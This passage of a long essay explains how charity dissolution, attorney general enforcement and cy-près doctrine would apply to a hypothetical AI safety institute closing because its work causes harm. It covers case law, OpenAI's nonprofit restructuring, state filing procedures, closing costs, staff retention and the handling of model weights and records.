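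New York's attorney general had more success against the Donald J. Trump Foundation. In June 2018 she sued to dissolve it, alleging that Donald Trump had used its money to settle his businesses' legal disputes and to help his 2016 presidential campaign. According to her petition, the board had not met since 1999. In December the foundation agreed to dissolve under a judge's supervision and to let the attorney general approve the charities that would receive its remaining money. The judge therefore never had to decide whether to order the dissolution. The following year the judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million for allowing his campaign to control money raised for veterans.

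In 2020 the next attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in New York in 1871, and the association fought the suit. She alleged that its executives had spent tens of millions of dollars on themselves and their associates. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for dissolution. He found that the alleged wrongdoing had mainly hurt the association, its members and its donors, and that less intrusive remedies could address it. He saw no public harm that would justify what he called the "corporate death penalty", and he worried about the free speech and assembly rights of millions of members. In 2024 a jury found that the longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, owed the association, which still operates, more than $4 million.

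A state that wants to dissolve a charity against its will must therefore ask a court for dissolution and pursue the request to the end, which Pennsylvania did not do. It must prove one of the grounds in its statutes, usually serious illegality or the complete failure of the charity's purpose, and persuade a judge that no milder remedy would work. Courts can remove directors, recover money or forbid particular activities, so they will seldom need to dissolve a charity that has staff, members and some lawful work. The Trump Foundation, by contrast, had no employees and hardly any independent existence, so its lawyers had little to defend.

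These cases come from only two states, and statutes differ from state to state. Delaware, for instance, lets its Court of Chancery revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses, misuses or fails to use its powers. But harm caused by honest, lawful work does not clearly fall under that rule either.

### The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit

Two months after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit. The group wanted the state to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to independent charities if the nonprofit was no longer carrying out its charitable purpose or if the business was really controlling it.

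California did not seek dissolution in response to the January 2024 request. The request had a serious argument behind it, since a charity that cannot dismiss the chief executive of its own subsidiary may not control much. But the nonprofit was solvent and active, nobody had proved that it had broken the law, and the state had an obvious milder remedy in strengthening the nonprofit's control.

Not for Private Gain asked for that milder remedy in April 2025. OpenAI was then planning to have a public benefit corporation run its business, while the nonprofit kept shares and did charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The letter urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand explanations and keep the nonprofit in control. Its signatories pointed out that donors had given $130.5 million to a charity, and that the two officials could enforce the charity's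 duty to the public. The public would lose that protection if control passed to the new corporation.

They also argued that building AI was only one way for OpenAI to pursue its mission, and never its legal purpose. Brockman had said that OpenAI's goal was not to be the one to build it. If that is right, the nonprofit's directors could stop developing AI without betraying the charity, which would give them more freedom than the hospital's directors had in New York.

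The following month, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. The October 2025 agreement let it restructure the business but left the Foundation in control. The attorneys general had used their power to preserve the charity's influence, which dissolution would have removed. The arrangement may not be permanent. Gioino reports that if the terms make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change them.

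Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought his own lawsuit over OpenAI's turn toward profit. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Even a wealthy co-founder, then, cannot count on a private lawsuit to resolve that question.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. A court that agrees with such a complaint can impose penalties or order the company to change particular practices. As long as those orders might work, a judge would have little reason to consider closing the company or its nonprofit.

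### Whether a court would accept harm as a reason

No board in these cases defended a closure by arguing that its own work did harm, so advice to an AI safety organization has to rest on general principles. A court would probably accept that argument from a charity's board, because the directors' first duty is to the charitable purpose. A finding that the work defeats that purpose is a better reason to close than the value of the hospital's land was.

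If the hypothetical institute's board valued its added benefit at 3 points a year and its added harm at 3, a judge would ask whether the directors had informed themselves, had no personal interest in the result and had honestly tried to serve the institute's purpose. The judge would not recalculate the figures or require scientific proof of the harm. An outside estimate of the harm, obtained before the vote, would help the directors on all three questions.

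The wording of the institute's purpose could matter a great deal. If its founding documents commit it to "reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence", its directors can say that closing directly serves this aim. If the documents commit it to "designing and publishing tests of AI models", an opponent could argue that the institute is doing what its founders and donors wanted, and that directors who dislike the results should resign. The board might then need a court's permission to use the money for anything else, even if the board was right about the harm. Founders who want later directors to be free to close the institute should write its purpose as an outcome rather than an activity.

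A public benefit corporation's directors could give the same reason for proposing dissolution, and the law would probably protect them as long as they had considered the shareholders' losses. But if the shareholders then refused to approve the dissolution, a judge could not approve it in their place. The directors could still stop the harmful work while they remained in office.

### Whether anyone could compel a board that disagrees

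If a board refuses to acknowledge the harm, outsiders can do very little. The public has no general right to sue a charity. Donors usually cannot sue over money they have given outright, though some can enforce the terms of a restricted gift. Members can vote out the directors they elected, but many research institutes have no members. A director who is outvoted can sue in some states, but would need to show misconduct or another legal ground, not just bad judgment.

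The remaining option is the attorney general, but Brody observes that few state attorneys general have the money or inclination for aggressive enforcement against charities. Brody also argues that they should concentrate on self-dealing and leave judgments about strategy to boards. An official who did want to act would find it very hard to prove that the organization's work was harmful. Christiano and Habryka both knew the work on RLHF well and still disagreed about whether it had done significant harm. A state lawyer would have to prove a similar claim to a judge who had never heard of the technique, while the organization's own experts testified that its work was useful.

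Officials may also have reasons to want an organization to stay. Brody describes how Pennsylvania's attorney general, while running for governor in 2002, went to court to stop a charitable school trust from selling control of the Hershey chocolate company. Selling the investment, worth more than $5 billion, would have spread the trust's risks. A campaign advertisement later credited him with saving 6,000 jobs. In another case, the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas sued to remove the board of a Kansas City hospital system during a sale, then settled for a new foundation in each state. An attorney general deciding whether to close a large AI company's charity would face similar temptations, with far more money at stake.

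An attorney general who suspected harm could use an inquiry to press a charity to change its work or replace its directors, even where a lawsuit would fail. Charities under investigation worry about losing donations, contracts and staff, so according to Brody they usually prefer a quiet settlement to a trial. Brody considers this dangerous because officials can privately obtain concessions that no court would have ordered. A funder can apply pressure more legitimately by declining to renew a grant, which requires no proof.

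Founders can make dissolution easier to enforce by tying it to facts a judge can readily decide, such as whether a date has passed or a panel has failed to file its report, rather than to whether the institute has made AI more dangerous, which a judge would never rule on. Pennsylvania law, for example, lets a nonprofit corporation's articles specify a limited period of existence, which is otherwise perpetual. If the hypothetical institute's articles ended its existence on July 1, 2029 unless the outside panel voted to renew it, directors who kept operating after that date without a renewal would be violating the articles, and an attorney general could challenge them without proving any harm.

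## How cy-près law decides where the assets go

When a charity dissolves, its property must still serve charitable work, and its directors cannot give it to whatever cause they now prefer. If a donor's purpose has failed, a court chooses a new use for the gift that is close to the original one. This doctrine is called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". It creates a problem for directors who are closing an organization because its work is harmful, since the charities nearest to its purpose may be doing the same work.

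### What a court has to find

Someone, usually a trustee or the attorney general, must show that a gift's particular purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 18-B, §413. Cy pres* adds "wasteful" to this list, as do the laws of many other states. Waste usually means that a gift provides far more money than its purpose needs. *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (Brody, 2004) describes a fund whose whole income was supposed to go each year to the Coast Guard Academy cadet with the best grade in physics and chemistry. The income was so large that the academy threatened to refuse the gift, and a federal court let it spend most of the money on science fellowships and visiting posts. But Brody also quotes a warning from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, that a purpose doesn't become wasteful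 just because somebody has found a better use for the money.

Traditionally, the court also had to find that the donor had a wider charitable intention. Someone who left money to an orphanage may have wanted to help orphans in general, or only that orphanage. Under the old rule, if the donor cared only about that orphanage and it closed, the money went back to the donor or the heirs. Magallanes explains in *Beyond Donor Intent* that the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, presumes a wider intention unless there is evidence against it. Courts now rarely let a charitable trust fail for lack of a wider intention.

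The court then chooses the new use. Older cases require the use nearest to the original purpose, while the Restatement (Third) requires only a purpose that "reasonably approximates" the original. In practice, judges often stay very close to the donor's words. In one example from Magallanes, a woman left her home to her church in 1899 as a house for its pastor. When the church later preferred to pay its pastor a housing allowance, a court let it sell the house but made it keep the proceeds in a separate fund for housing pastors.

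### Money for ending slavery, after slavery had ended

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to a board of trustees to turn public opinion against slavery through books, newspapers and speeches. He left another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. While the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court was considering whether these gifts were valid, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Some of Jackson's heirs argued that the trust had ended because its purpose was fulfilled.

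In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), the court disagreed. It found that Jackson had wanted to improve the lives of Black Americans, which abolition alone had not achieved, and that he had hoped his trustees would become a permanent organization. It also cited English charities for lepers and plague victims, which had continued after the diseases disappeared. The court therefore had to find a new use for the money, and the trustees could not agree on one.

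Their disagreement was part of a larger quarrel over whether the American Anti-Slavery Society should dissolve. In May 1865 William Lloyd Garrison, its president, proposed dissolving it because slavery was ending. Wendell Phillips replied that freed people would not be safe until they could vote. The members voted 118 to 48 to continue, and Garrison stepped down. Phillips led the society until it dissolved in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. The two men agreed about the facts but disagreed about the society's purpose, which Garrison thought was to end slavery and Phillips thought was to make Black people equal citizens.

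Both men were also trustees of Jackson's money. Phillips and three others wanted to give part of it to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, the society's weekly newspaper, and the rest to a commission that ran schools for freed people in the South. Garrison and the other two wanted the schools to have all of it. An official appointed by the court reported that a paper with a circulation of no more than 3,000 would do very little for freed people. The court chose the schools, and directed what remained of the smaller gift, $1,049.90, to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

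Phillips and his allies still would not pay the schools more than $5,000, and wanted to spend the rest on winning the vote. In *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court removed all four from the board because the schools urgently needed the money and the four said they would rather lose their positions than pay. The court added that it could not have approved the campaign for the vote anyway, because it was political and so not charitable. It had already struck down Jackson's gift to promote women's rights for the same reason. Courts today are more tolerant of charities that seek changes in the law, though federal tax rules still limit how much a charity can lobby.

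Once the court had chosen a use, the trustees had to follow it, even though Phillips may well have been right that the vote mattered more than schools. The directors of an AI institute could likewise agree to close it but disagree over who should get its money. They would do better to settle that before asking a court to approve anything.

### Why a better use was not enough

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left oil company shares to a charitable trust. Her will limited the money to helping the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin. The tax authorities valued the shares at about $11.7 million. Four years later the shares sold for $253 million, and Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

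The San Francisco Foundation, which chose the trust's grants, served Marin and four other counties with greater needs. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the trust's income in those four counties. It argued that keeping all the money in Marin had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", but did not claim that Marin had run out of good projects. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) quotes a memorandum in which the foundation's own director had reported, a year before the request, that worthwhile applications from Marin substantially exceeded the income available.

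The trial lasted nearly six months and involved about three dozen lawyers. The judge excluded evidence about needs in other counties, and in July 1986 the foundation withdrew its request and resigned from the trust. In August the judge ruled that cy-près did not apply. Nobody appealed, so the ruling binds no other court. Dale argues that the foundation had needed an appeal because it was asking for more than the existing law allowed.

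John Simon, a Yale law professor, made the respectable argument that Buck would have written her will differently if she had known how much she was giving away, but the judge found that she wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever its value. The ruling fits the Restatement's later warning about better uses, though few people would design a system that kept $253 million in one rich county. A board with a restricted gift should assume that a court will not lift the restriction just because another use would be more cost-effective.

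### Whether harm counts as failure of purpose

A purpose that does harm is different from one that merely does less good than another would. The most helpful authority for a board is an older summary, the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, which the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania quoted in the fire company case. Under section 399, comment q, a purpose that someone could still carry out is impracticable if carrying it out "would fail to accomplish the general charitable intention" of the donor. Magallanes gives a similar modern definition, under which a purpose is impracticable if following it literally would defeat or substantially impair the aims of the trust.

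Suppose a donor gave the hypothetical institute $3 million for a research program on dangerous abilities in AI models, intending to make AI safer. If the program now makes AI more dangerous, continuing it defeats the donor's general intention. The purpose has then become impracticable under the wording of comment q, even though the researchers could continue the work for years.

Courts accept the general principle, but applying it to harm caused by the charity's own work is an inference. No judge in the cases above redirected a gift because the work it paid for was harmful. An opinion from the New Jersey Courts describes a related argument by a city, which contended that a donated painting of Columbus had racist implications, that displaying it caused continuing harm, and that the trust's purpose was therefore impracticable. A lawyer might frame the claim in a similar way, but the city's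 argument is not evidence that judges will accept it.

Opponents could cite cases too. Under *Jackson v. Phillips*, a court may not change a workable gift for reasons of "policy or convenience". In *Wesley United Methodist Church v. Harvard College* (Massachusetts, 1974), the court allowed a change to a scholarship fund but wrote that cy-près does not apply to a trust that "remains capable of meaningful application". A donor's family could argue that the research is plainly workable and that its effect on AI companies is a matter of policy.

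The board's answer should depend on how bad the program is. Suppose that on the earlier test it adds 4 points of benefit and 2.4 points of harm a year. The directors may be right to stop it because the money would do more good elsewhere, but the San Francisco Foundation made that argument, and it would probably lose in court. If the program adds 2 points of benefit and 5 of harm, the directors can make the stronger argument that it defeats its own purpose. So some programs will be harmful enough to justify closing them, but not enough to persuade a court to release the money.

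Proving the harm would also be unpleasant. To show that spending in Marin was inefficient, the San Francisco Foundation called its own staff to criticize grants that it had praised for years. Lawyers in the case called the list of these grants the "hit list". The groups on it felt betrayed and fought harder to have the foundation removed, and the staff who had made the grants felt attacked. The foundation's director later told Dale that he would have opposed the lawsuit if anyone had warned him about this. The foundation's lawyer disputed his account, saying that the witnesses had praised the grants. Legal fees, all paid from the trust, came to more than $12 million, which is as much as the hypothetical institute owns.

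### Trusts and corporations

Cy-près began as a rule for trusts, and trustees who want to change a trust's purpose must normally ask a court. Directors of a nonprofit corporation can usually amend its purposes themselves, though some states require them to notify the attorney general or get a court's approval. Brody doubts that judges should apply the full trust rule to corporations, because directors might then think it legally safer to continue as before while the organization deteriorates. Her concern applies well to an institute whose work has become harmful.

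The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, set a looser standard for corporations in *Matter of Multiple Sclerosis Serv Org* (1986). The charity's founders had left a local chapter of the National Multiple Sclerosis Society in 1965 because the society concentrated on research and they wanted to help patients live with the disease. They ran a center in Brooklyn for 17 years, offering meals, outings, transport and counseling, until money ran short and the volunteers grew old.

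After selling the center, they had about $155,000 left. They made unannounced visits to possible recipients and chose four charities, which served disturbed children, mentally disabled adults, blind people, and children with cancer. None specialized in multiple sclerosis. The national society's New York City chapter objected that donors had given the money for patients with that disease, and the attorney general also objected.

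A lower court ruled that the money had to go to a purpose as near as possible to the original, which favored the chapter. The New York Court of Appeals reversed. It noted that New York's statute requires only that recipients engage in "substantially similar" activities. The directors make the first choice, and judges should not lightly set it aside. A judge must consider where the money came from, the charity's stated purposes, what it actually did, how the recipients compare, and the board's reasons. The judges called this "quasi cy pres". They sent the case back for a hearing, so they never decided whether the four charities qualified. Gifts restricted by a donor must still meet the stricter test.

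Some other states are stricter than New York. Massachusetts requires a dissolving charity to ask its highest court to direct the money to "similar public charitable purposes". Brody reports that California is stricter still, and once required a charity to spend the proceeds from selling its hospital on running a hospital. Many AI safety groups are based in California, so their directors should not rely on the New York case.

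In *Blocker v. State* (1986), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas held that property given to a charity without conditions is still a gift to the charity's stated purposes. The directors of a Houston music school had voted to dissolve it and give its property to the estate of one of its founders, from which three of the four directors stood to inherit. They argued that the school had received the property without restrictions. The court upheld a decision to give everything to a new conservatory instead.

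### When the similar charities do similar harm

Suppose the institute closes because developers train stronger models on the tests it publishes. The most similar charity is another group that publishes tests. If that group received the institute's money, the same harm would continue there and might increase.

One reply is that the law requires similar aims, not similar methods. The institute aims to reduce the dangers of AI, and so does a charity that studies the legal liability of AI companies. *Jackson v. Phillips* supports this well. Jackson's will named newspapers as a method, and one newspaper, the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, had nearly thirty years' experience of that work. The court still chose schools, which the will never mentioned, because they would do more for the people Jackson had wanted to help.

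The reply is weaker in New York, where the statute compares recipients by their activities. The New York Court of Appeals gave less weight to a charity's stated purposes than to what it did. By that measure, a group that publishes tests looks more suitable than a group of lawyers. However, the board can describe the institute's activity more broadly, as research into the dangers of AI. The trial judge in the multiple sclerosis case accepted a description at least as broad, under which all four charities helped permanently disabled people function as well as possible. A New York board also only has to choose a charity that is similar enough, not the most similar one. Its reasons for the choice count too, and a finding that publishing tests does harm is a very good reason to avoid other groups that publish them.

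The argument from aims should therefore be enough for an institute with one harmful method. It fails if the directors think the whole field is harmful, as Habryka feared when Lightcone closed its offices. They might then want to spend the money on malaria nets, but that would not reduce the dangers of AI. They would also find it hard to persuade a judge that the purpose had failed while dozens of other groups were pursuing it. Their best option is probably to choose the recipient whose work is least likely to speed up AI.

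Rewriting the institute's purposes before closing it would be a risky way for the directors to escape the problem, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986) shows. Hahnemann, a charity founded to run a homeopathic hospital, planned to sell the hospital to a business and become a grant-maker. In September 1985 its board added a new purpose covering anything that promoted public health.

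The judges allowed the amendment and held that the charity could make grants without dissolving. But they ruled that it could not spend older donations, even unrestricted ones, on the broad new purpose. The ruling depended on unusual facts. A trust had paid for the hospital building, and the charity's bylaws promised never to depart from the trust's terms.

The judges also commented that, in general, a charity should not be able to redirect its existing funds just by amending its purposes. They agreed with the attorney general that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect it to start experimenting on live animals. This comment does not bind later courts, but other judges may well find it persuasive. Similarly, in New York, *Alco Gravure, Inc. v. Knapp Foundation* requires the quasi-cy-près test when a foundation amends its purposes before dissolving.

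An institute that expects to need wider purposes should therefore adopt them early and record whether each gift arrived before or after the change. An amendment made in the month before dissolution will probably free very little money.

The board can also put conditions on what it gives. Without conditions, a charity in New York that receives money from a dissolved one can use it without restriction. The institute could require that the recipient of its final grant never spend the money on tests that developers can train on. The attorney general could enforce that condition after the institute had ceased to exist.

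### Dividing the institute's $12 million

Donors gave the institute $7 million without restrictions, $3 million for one research program, and $2 million as an endowment for fellowships, so the directors cannot hand over the full $12 million as one sum. Closing will cost $2.4 million.

| Money | Amount left | Who chooses the new use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | $4.6 million | The directors, with official approval in some states | Similar purposes or activities |
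| Research program | $3 million | The donor and directors together, or a court | The donor's purpose |
| Fellowship endowment | $2 million | A court, unless the gift's terms name a successor | Fellowships in the same or a nearby field |

The closing costs all come out of the unrestricted money, because donors gave the rest for particular uses. That leaves $9.6 million, slightly more than half of it restricted. If donors had restricted $10 million instead of $5 million, the institute could not have fully paid for this closure.

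The directors have the most freedom with the $4.6 million, especially before the institute dissolves. An operating charity can make grants for anything within its stated purposes, and the New York rule about similar activities applies only to what is left when it dissolves. So while winding down, the institute could give much of the money to groups that share its aim but not its method. If it tried to give away nearly everything at once, officials might treat that as a dissolution, and some states require notice of such transfers anyway. The directors should tell the attorney general what they are planning.

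The directors should first read the $3 million gift agreement, which may specify what happens if the program ends. If it doesn't, and the donor is alive, they can ask the donor to lift the restriction. Brody describes a uniform act, adopted in 47 jurisdictions by 2004, that lets a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. A later version, now law in nearly every state, keeps this rule. The money must still serve the charity's own purposes. Donors who wanted to make AI safer have good reason to agree once the directors explain the harm, though some will be offended or doubt the evidence.

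If the donor has died or refuses to lift the restriction, closing the institute does not by itself remove it. Another charity could run the same program, so a court would probably transfer the gift with its restriction intact. That is the right result if the program is harmless. If the program is the source of the harm, the directors should ask the court for a new use before they give up the money, because a charity that has just received $3 million for a program is unlikely to tell a judge that the program is dangerous. The directors cannot bypass the court through a private deal with the donor's heirs and a friendly charity. The New York decision *Matter of Hummel* (2006) holds that such parties may not decide among themselves who receives a failed restricted gift.

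At 4% a year, the $2 million endowment pays out $80,000, enough for about one fellow. The simplest solution is to transfer it to a university or another charity that already runs fellowships. If the terms require fellows to work at the institute's office, a court can change that fairly easily, because the rule for administrative terms is more flexible than cy-près. If the directors have a more serious objection, for example that most past fellows now build more powerful models at frontier AI companies, they could ask the court to limit future fellowships to subjects such as AI policy. Judging by the case of the pastor's house, a court is much more likely to adjust the fellowships than to abolish them.

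Better gift agreements would prevent most of these difficulties. Brody advises charities and donors to agree at the outset on how a restriction may change. A donor to the institute could let two-thirds of the directors move the money to another project if they find that the first one increases the danger from AI. The threshold should not be too high. The San Francisco Foundation's rules let its committee change a gift's purpose without going to court, but only by unanimous vote. Four members voted to change the Buck Trust, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation went to court.

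### Assets that are dangerous to pass on

Conditions on a grant of money work fairly well because officials can enforce them afterwards. They are much less useful for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and nobody can reliably get every copy back. The hypothetical institute might own unusually dangerous weights, such as those of a model whose safeguards its researchers removed to see what it would do. If the charity with the most similar work has poor security, it would be a bad place to send those weights.

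Deleting the weights is often the safest course, but directors also have a duty to protect a charity's assets. If a developer would pay for the weights, an opponent could call deletion a waste of charitable property. The directors can reply that their duty is to the institute's purpose, and that property that can only be used against that purpose has no charitable value. This argument is strong but inferred from general principles. The directors should get an outside expert's written opinion and tell the attorney general before they delete anything valuable. If a court must approve the plan for the assets, they should include the deletion in the plan and ask to file any dangerous details under seal.

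Unpublished findings are harder to get rid of because the researchers remember them. Suppose the institute has discovered a way to make several companies' models help with biological weapons. If it deletes its files and closes, the weakness will still be there, and the companies may not know about it. The institute should report the finding to them and to a government body that tests AI models before destroying its own copies. Secret test questions stop being useful once developers train on them, so the institute should give them to a tester that can keep them secret, or else delete them.

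User data raises a further problem because the organization made promises to the people the data describes. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism reported that the company had once been valued at more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. People tell such companions things they would tell few others. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected in November to a sale of users' chats.

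In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The officials' objections may have helped protect those younger users, but adults' private conversations are still due to pass to a new owner.

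Cy-près does not apply to Character.AI because it is a business, but a charity that runs out of money can end up in a similar position. In bankruptcy, creditors want the highest price for whatever the organization owns, and they may object if it destroys something a buyer would pay for. An institute that has interviewed whistleblowers, or recorded volunteers' conversations with AI models, should therefore delete or return that data while it can still pay its debts, except for anything that the law, a lawsuit or an investigation requires it to keep.

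A frontier AI company that closed because its models were dangerous would have this problem on a far larger scale, since the most likely buyer for its model weights is a rival. Directors of a public benefit corporation might justify deleting the weights as a public benefit, but only if the company could pay its debts without selling them. If Anthropic closed, its computing suppliers could claim enormous sums for broken contracts, and they might well insist that the weights be sold.

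## Carrying out a planned closure

A board that has voted to close, and knows roughly who should get the money, may still have more than a year of work ahead. *It's Time to Go* (Gilani, Misir and colleagues, 2021), a workbook for Canadian charities, quotes a manager who needed 18 months to close the head office of ArtsSmarts, an arts group. The workbook advises boards to set a closing date straight after the vote, because staff cannot plan without one. Where officials must approve the closure, a board can promise only the date work will stop, because it does not control when the legal entity will end.

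### The filings in New York

Suppose the hypothetical institute is incorporated in New York, where the procedure is unusually long. The June 2026 guide from Lawyers Alliance for New York sets out these steps for a solvent charity with assets:

1. The board adopts a plan of dissolution, which lists the institute's assets at fair market value, its debts and the expected costs of closing.
2. Any members with voting rights approve the plan by a two-thirds vote. The institute has no members, so it skips this step.
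3. The institute asks the attorney general to approve the plan and the recipients. For each recipient it attaches the founding documents, the latest financial report, and a sworn statement of its purposes and tax-exempt status.
4. After the attorney general approves, the institute has 270 days to pay its debts, finish its business and distribute its assets.
5. It prepares a final financial report showing that it has nothing left and owes nothing, then asks the attorney general to approve a certificate of dissolution.
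6. It gets the consent of the state tax department, and of New York City's finance commissioner if it has run up taxes or other liabilities there.
7. It files the certificate with the Department of State and pays $30. The institute then no longer exists in law.

According to the guide, the board's vote needs a simple majority of the directors present. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires two-thirds for a charity unless the charity's own documents set another number. Both rules require four votes if all six of the institute's directors attend, but if only five attend, the guide's rule requires three and the statute still requires four. The institute must also send each director notice of the meeting by certified mail 30 to 60 days ahead.

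The attorney general's first review is the hardest part to schedule. Lawyers Alliance for New York's *Closing the Doors* (2026) warns that it often takes months or even years, and the 270 days don't begin until it ends. A month's notice, a six-month review and the full 270 days come to about 16 months. New York State Senate's *Carrying out the plan of dissolution and distribution of assets* (2014) lets the attorney general extend the 270 days for good cause, by 30 days to a year each time. Creditors who receive formal notice generally have at least six months to make their claims, so the institute should send those notices at the start.

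A very small charity, with no more than $25,000 set aside for closing costs and no more than $10,000 in debts, can carry out its plan first and ask for approval only once. It can get down to these limits by spending money on its ordinary work, but not by giving what is left to another charity.

California requires one approval instead of two. According to the California Attorney General's *Dissolution*, a majority of the board (or of the members, where they decide) votes to wind up the charity and files a certificate saying so. The charity then asks the attorney general for a written waiver of objections, in a letter that must explain why it is dissolving and how much each recipient will get. Without the waiver, the charity needs a court decree.

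In Massachusetts, a majority of the directors can authorize a request to dissolve, but a charity with assets must normally take the request to the state's highest court, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 11A*. The attorney general's office reviews the papers first. A judge then orders the transfer of the assets, and the charity must prove it made the transfer before the court enters a final judgment. *Resources for Addressing a Changing Landscape* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists common mistakes, including sums that don't add up and never transferring the assets after the judge's order.

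An American charity of the institute's size also files a final federal tax return, whichever state it is based in. The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the charity terminates, so a charity that ends on August 31 must file by January 15. The charity attaches Schedule N, which lists what it gave away, when, what it was worth and who received it.

### What closing costs

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the institute's payroll is $300,000 a month and that the closure takes nine months.

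| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Full staff for four months | $1,200,000 |
| A quarter of the staff for five months | $375,000 |
| Two months' severance for everyone | $600,000 |
| Legal work, insurance and archives | $225,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,400,000** |

The total equals eight months' payroll. It includes insurance that protects the directors against claims made after the institute has closed, but leaves out rent, unused leave and the penalty for ending the lease early. It also doesn't allow for a slow review by the attorney general. If the review took six months, the full staff could finish their work in the first four, and five people could then stay on for 11 months instead of five months. That would add $450,000. Keeping all 20 people idle during the review and starting the nine-month closure afterward would add $1.8 million.

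The institute has to pay for all of this from its $7 million of unrestricted money. With no new donations, and counting only payroll, that would fall to $2.4 million in about 15 months. A board that wants to close the institute properly must decide before then, or within 14 months if it expects a six-month review.

A charity that has waited too long to plan its closure can ask for help. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a group of New York funders, which had long paid for mergers, has begun to pay for wind-downs too.

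### Whom to tell, and in what order

The board should hear everything first, then the staff, the funders, the grantees and finally the public. Nonprofit Quarterly recommends strict secrecy until the board has decided, partly because news of a possible closure could send staff looking for jobs when a last appeal for money might still save the organization. That reason hardly applies to a board worried about harm, which needs its staff's help to find out what effects their work has had. It can say openly that it is reviewing the institute's effects and keep only its discussion of the vote private.

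News of the vote will travel fast in a field as small as AI safety. The institute could tell its staff in the morning, call its main funders that afternoon, write to grantees and research partners the next day, and make a public announcement within the week. It should tell each group that the directors have voted to close and are seeking the attorney general's approval, because the closure is not yet final. Soon after the vote, a California organization files the certificate that opens the process with the state. Green (2013), in *Creating a Comprehensive Plan to Dissolve a Nonprofit Organization*, points out that a certificate of dissolution is a public record, so a journalist may find it before the organization is ready to answer questions.

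The order in which people are told can change if an organization depends on someone most organizations don't. When Pine Street, a Boston charity, was merging with another, it told the mayor and other elected officials right after its employees because it relied heavily on government money. An institute that tests unreleased models under contract might need to call the government body that uses its results before it calls donors.

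Managers should be ready to tell employees their last day, their severance and whether they will get a reference. Employees will also hear that their work did damage. The chief executive of Diabetes Canada told Gilani and colleagues that during layoffs she presented the decisions as her own, so that nobody would think their manager had chosen them to be laid off. The institute's chair could do the same, and explain that the board is judging the effects of the work, not the people who did it.

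### Keeping the people needed to the end

The five people who stay longest should include someone who knows the accounts, someone who can deal with the lawyers, and a researcher who knows which files are dangerous. The researcher will probably be the hardest to keep.

The Orfalea Foundation, a family foundation that spent all its money, gave employees at least four months' notice and severance whenever they left, with extra pay for those who stayed until their agreed date. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Lessons from the Orfalea Foundation Sunset*, the foundation reports that keeping staff was easier than it had expected, but keeping them motivated was quite hard after their jobs changed from building partnerships to writing down lessons.

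Severance paid regardless of when employees leave is fair, but it gives them no reason to stay. The institute could offer its last five employees two extra months' pay if they remain to the end, which at average salaries would add $150,000 to the budget. It should also help them look for new jobs while they are still working. A manager at the MAVA Foundation, which planned to close in 2023, described keeping staff and preparing them for new jobs as competing objectives, since well-prepared employees may leave early. Agreeing on a later start date with the new employer would often solve this.

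### Records, unfinished research and promises

In a 2025 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jim Fruchterman and Steve Francis urge nonprofits that are closing to give their work away. They suggest putting documents and software under licenses that let anyone reuse them, paying in advance to keep the website up for at least a year, and naming people who can explain the material later. They want staff to choose what to save, because an outsider who arrives years afterwards won't know what matters.

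This is good advice for most charities, but not for one that is closing because developers train models on its tests. An open license lets businesses use the material too, and Fruchterman and Francis look forward to people adding it to the training data of future AI models. The institute should publish its general findings and its account of what went wrong, but withhold its unpublished tests.

The institute should name someone to hold the records it is required to keep, such as its accounts, and set aside money for storage. If a New York court supervises the dissolution, it can also rule on the destruction of records.

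The researchers can complete each unfinished project within the four months, hand it over, or stop and publish what they have. A project that contributes to the harm should stop at once, even if it is nearly done. The institute should also pay any grant it has legally promised, release research partners from joint work, and tell applicants for its fellowships whether anyone else will consider them. The Long-Term Future Fund promised in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* to tell applicants directly if it passed their applications to the new fund's team.

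### Why the reasons should be public

When directors close an institute partly to warn others, the warning fails if outsiders can't tell why it closed. People will assume the money ran out, because it usually has. Green advises that an organization need not disclose its full reasons for closing and should choose its words to protect its reputation, but that advice suits a charity that merely ran out of money. OpenAI's board said so little when it fired Altman in 2023 that others supplied the explanation. Lightcone published its reasons, which gave its critics something definite to dispute.

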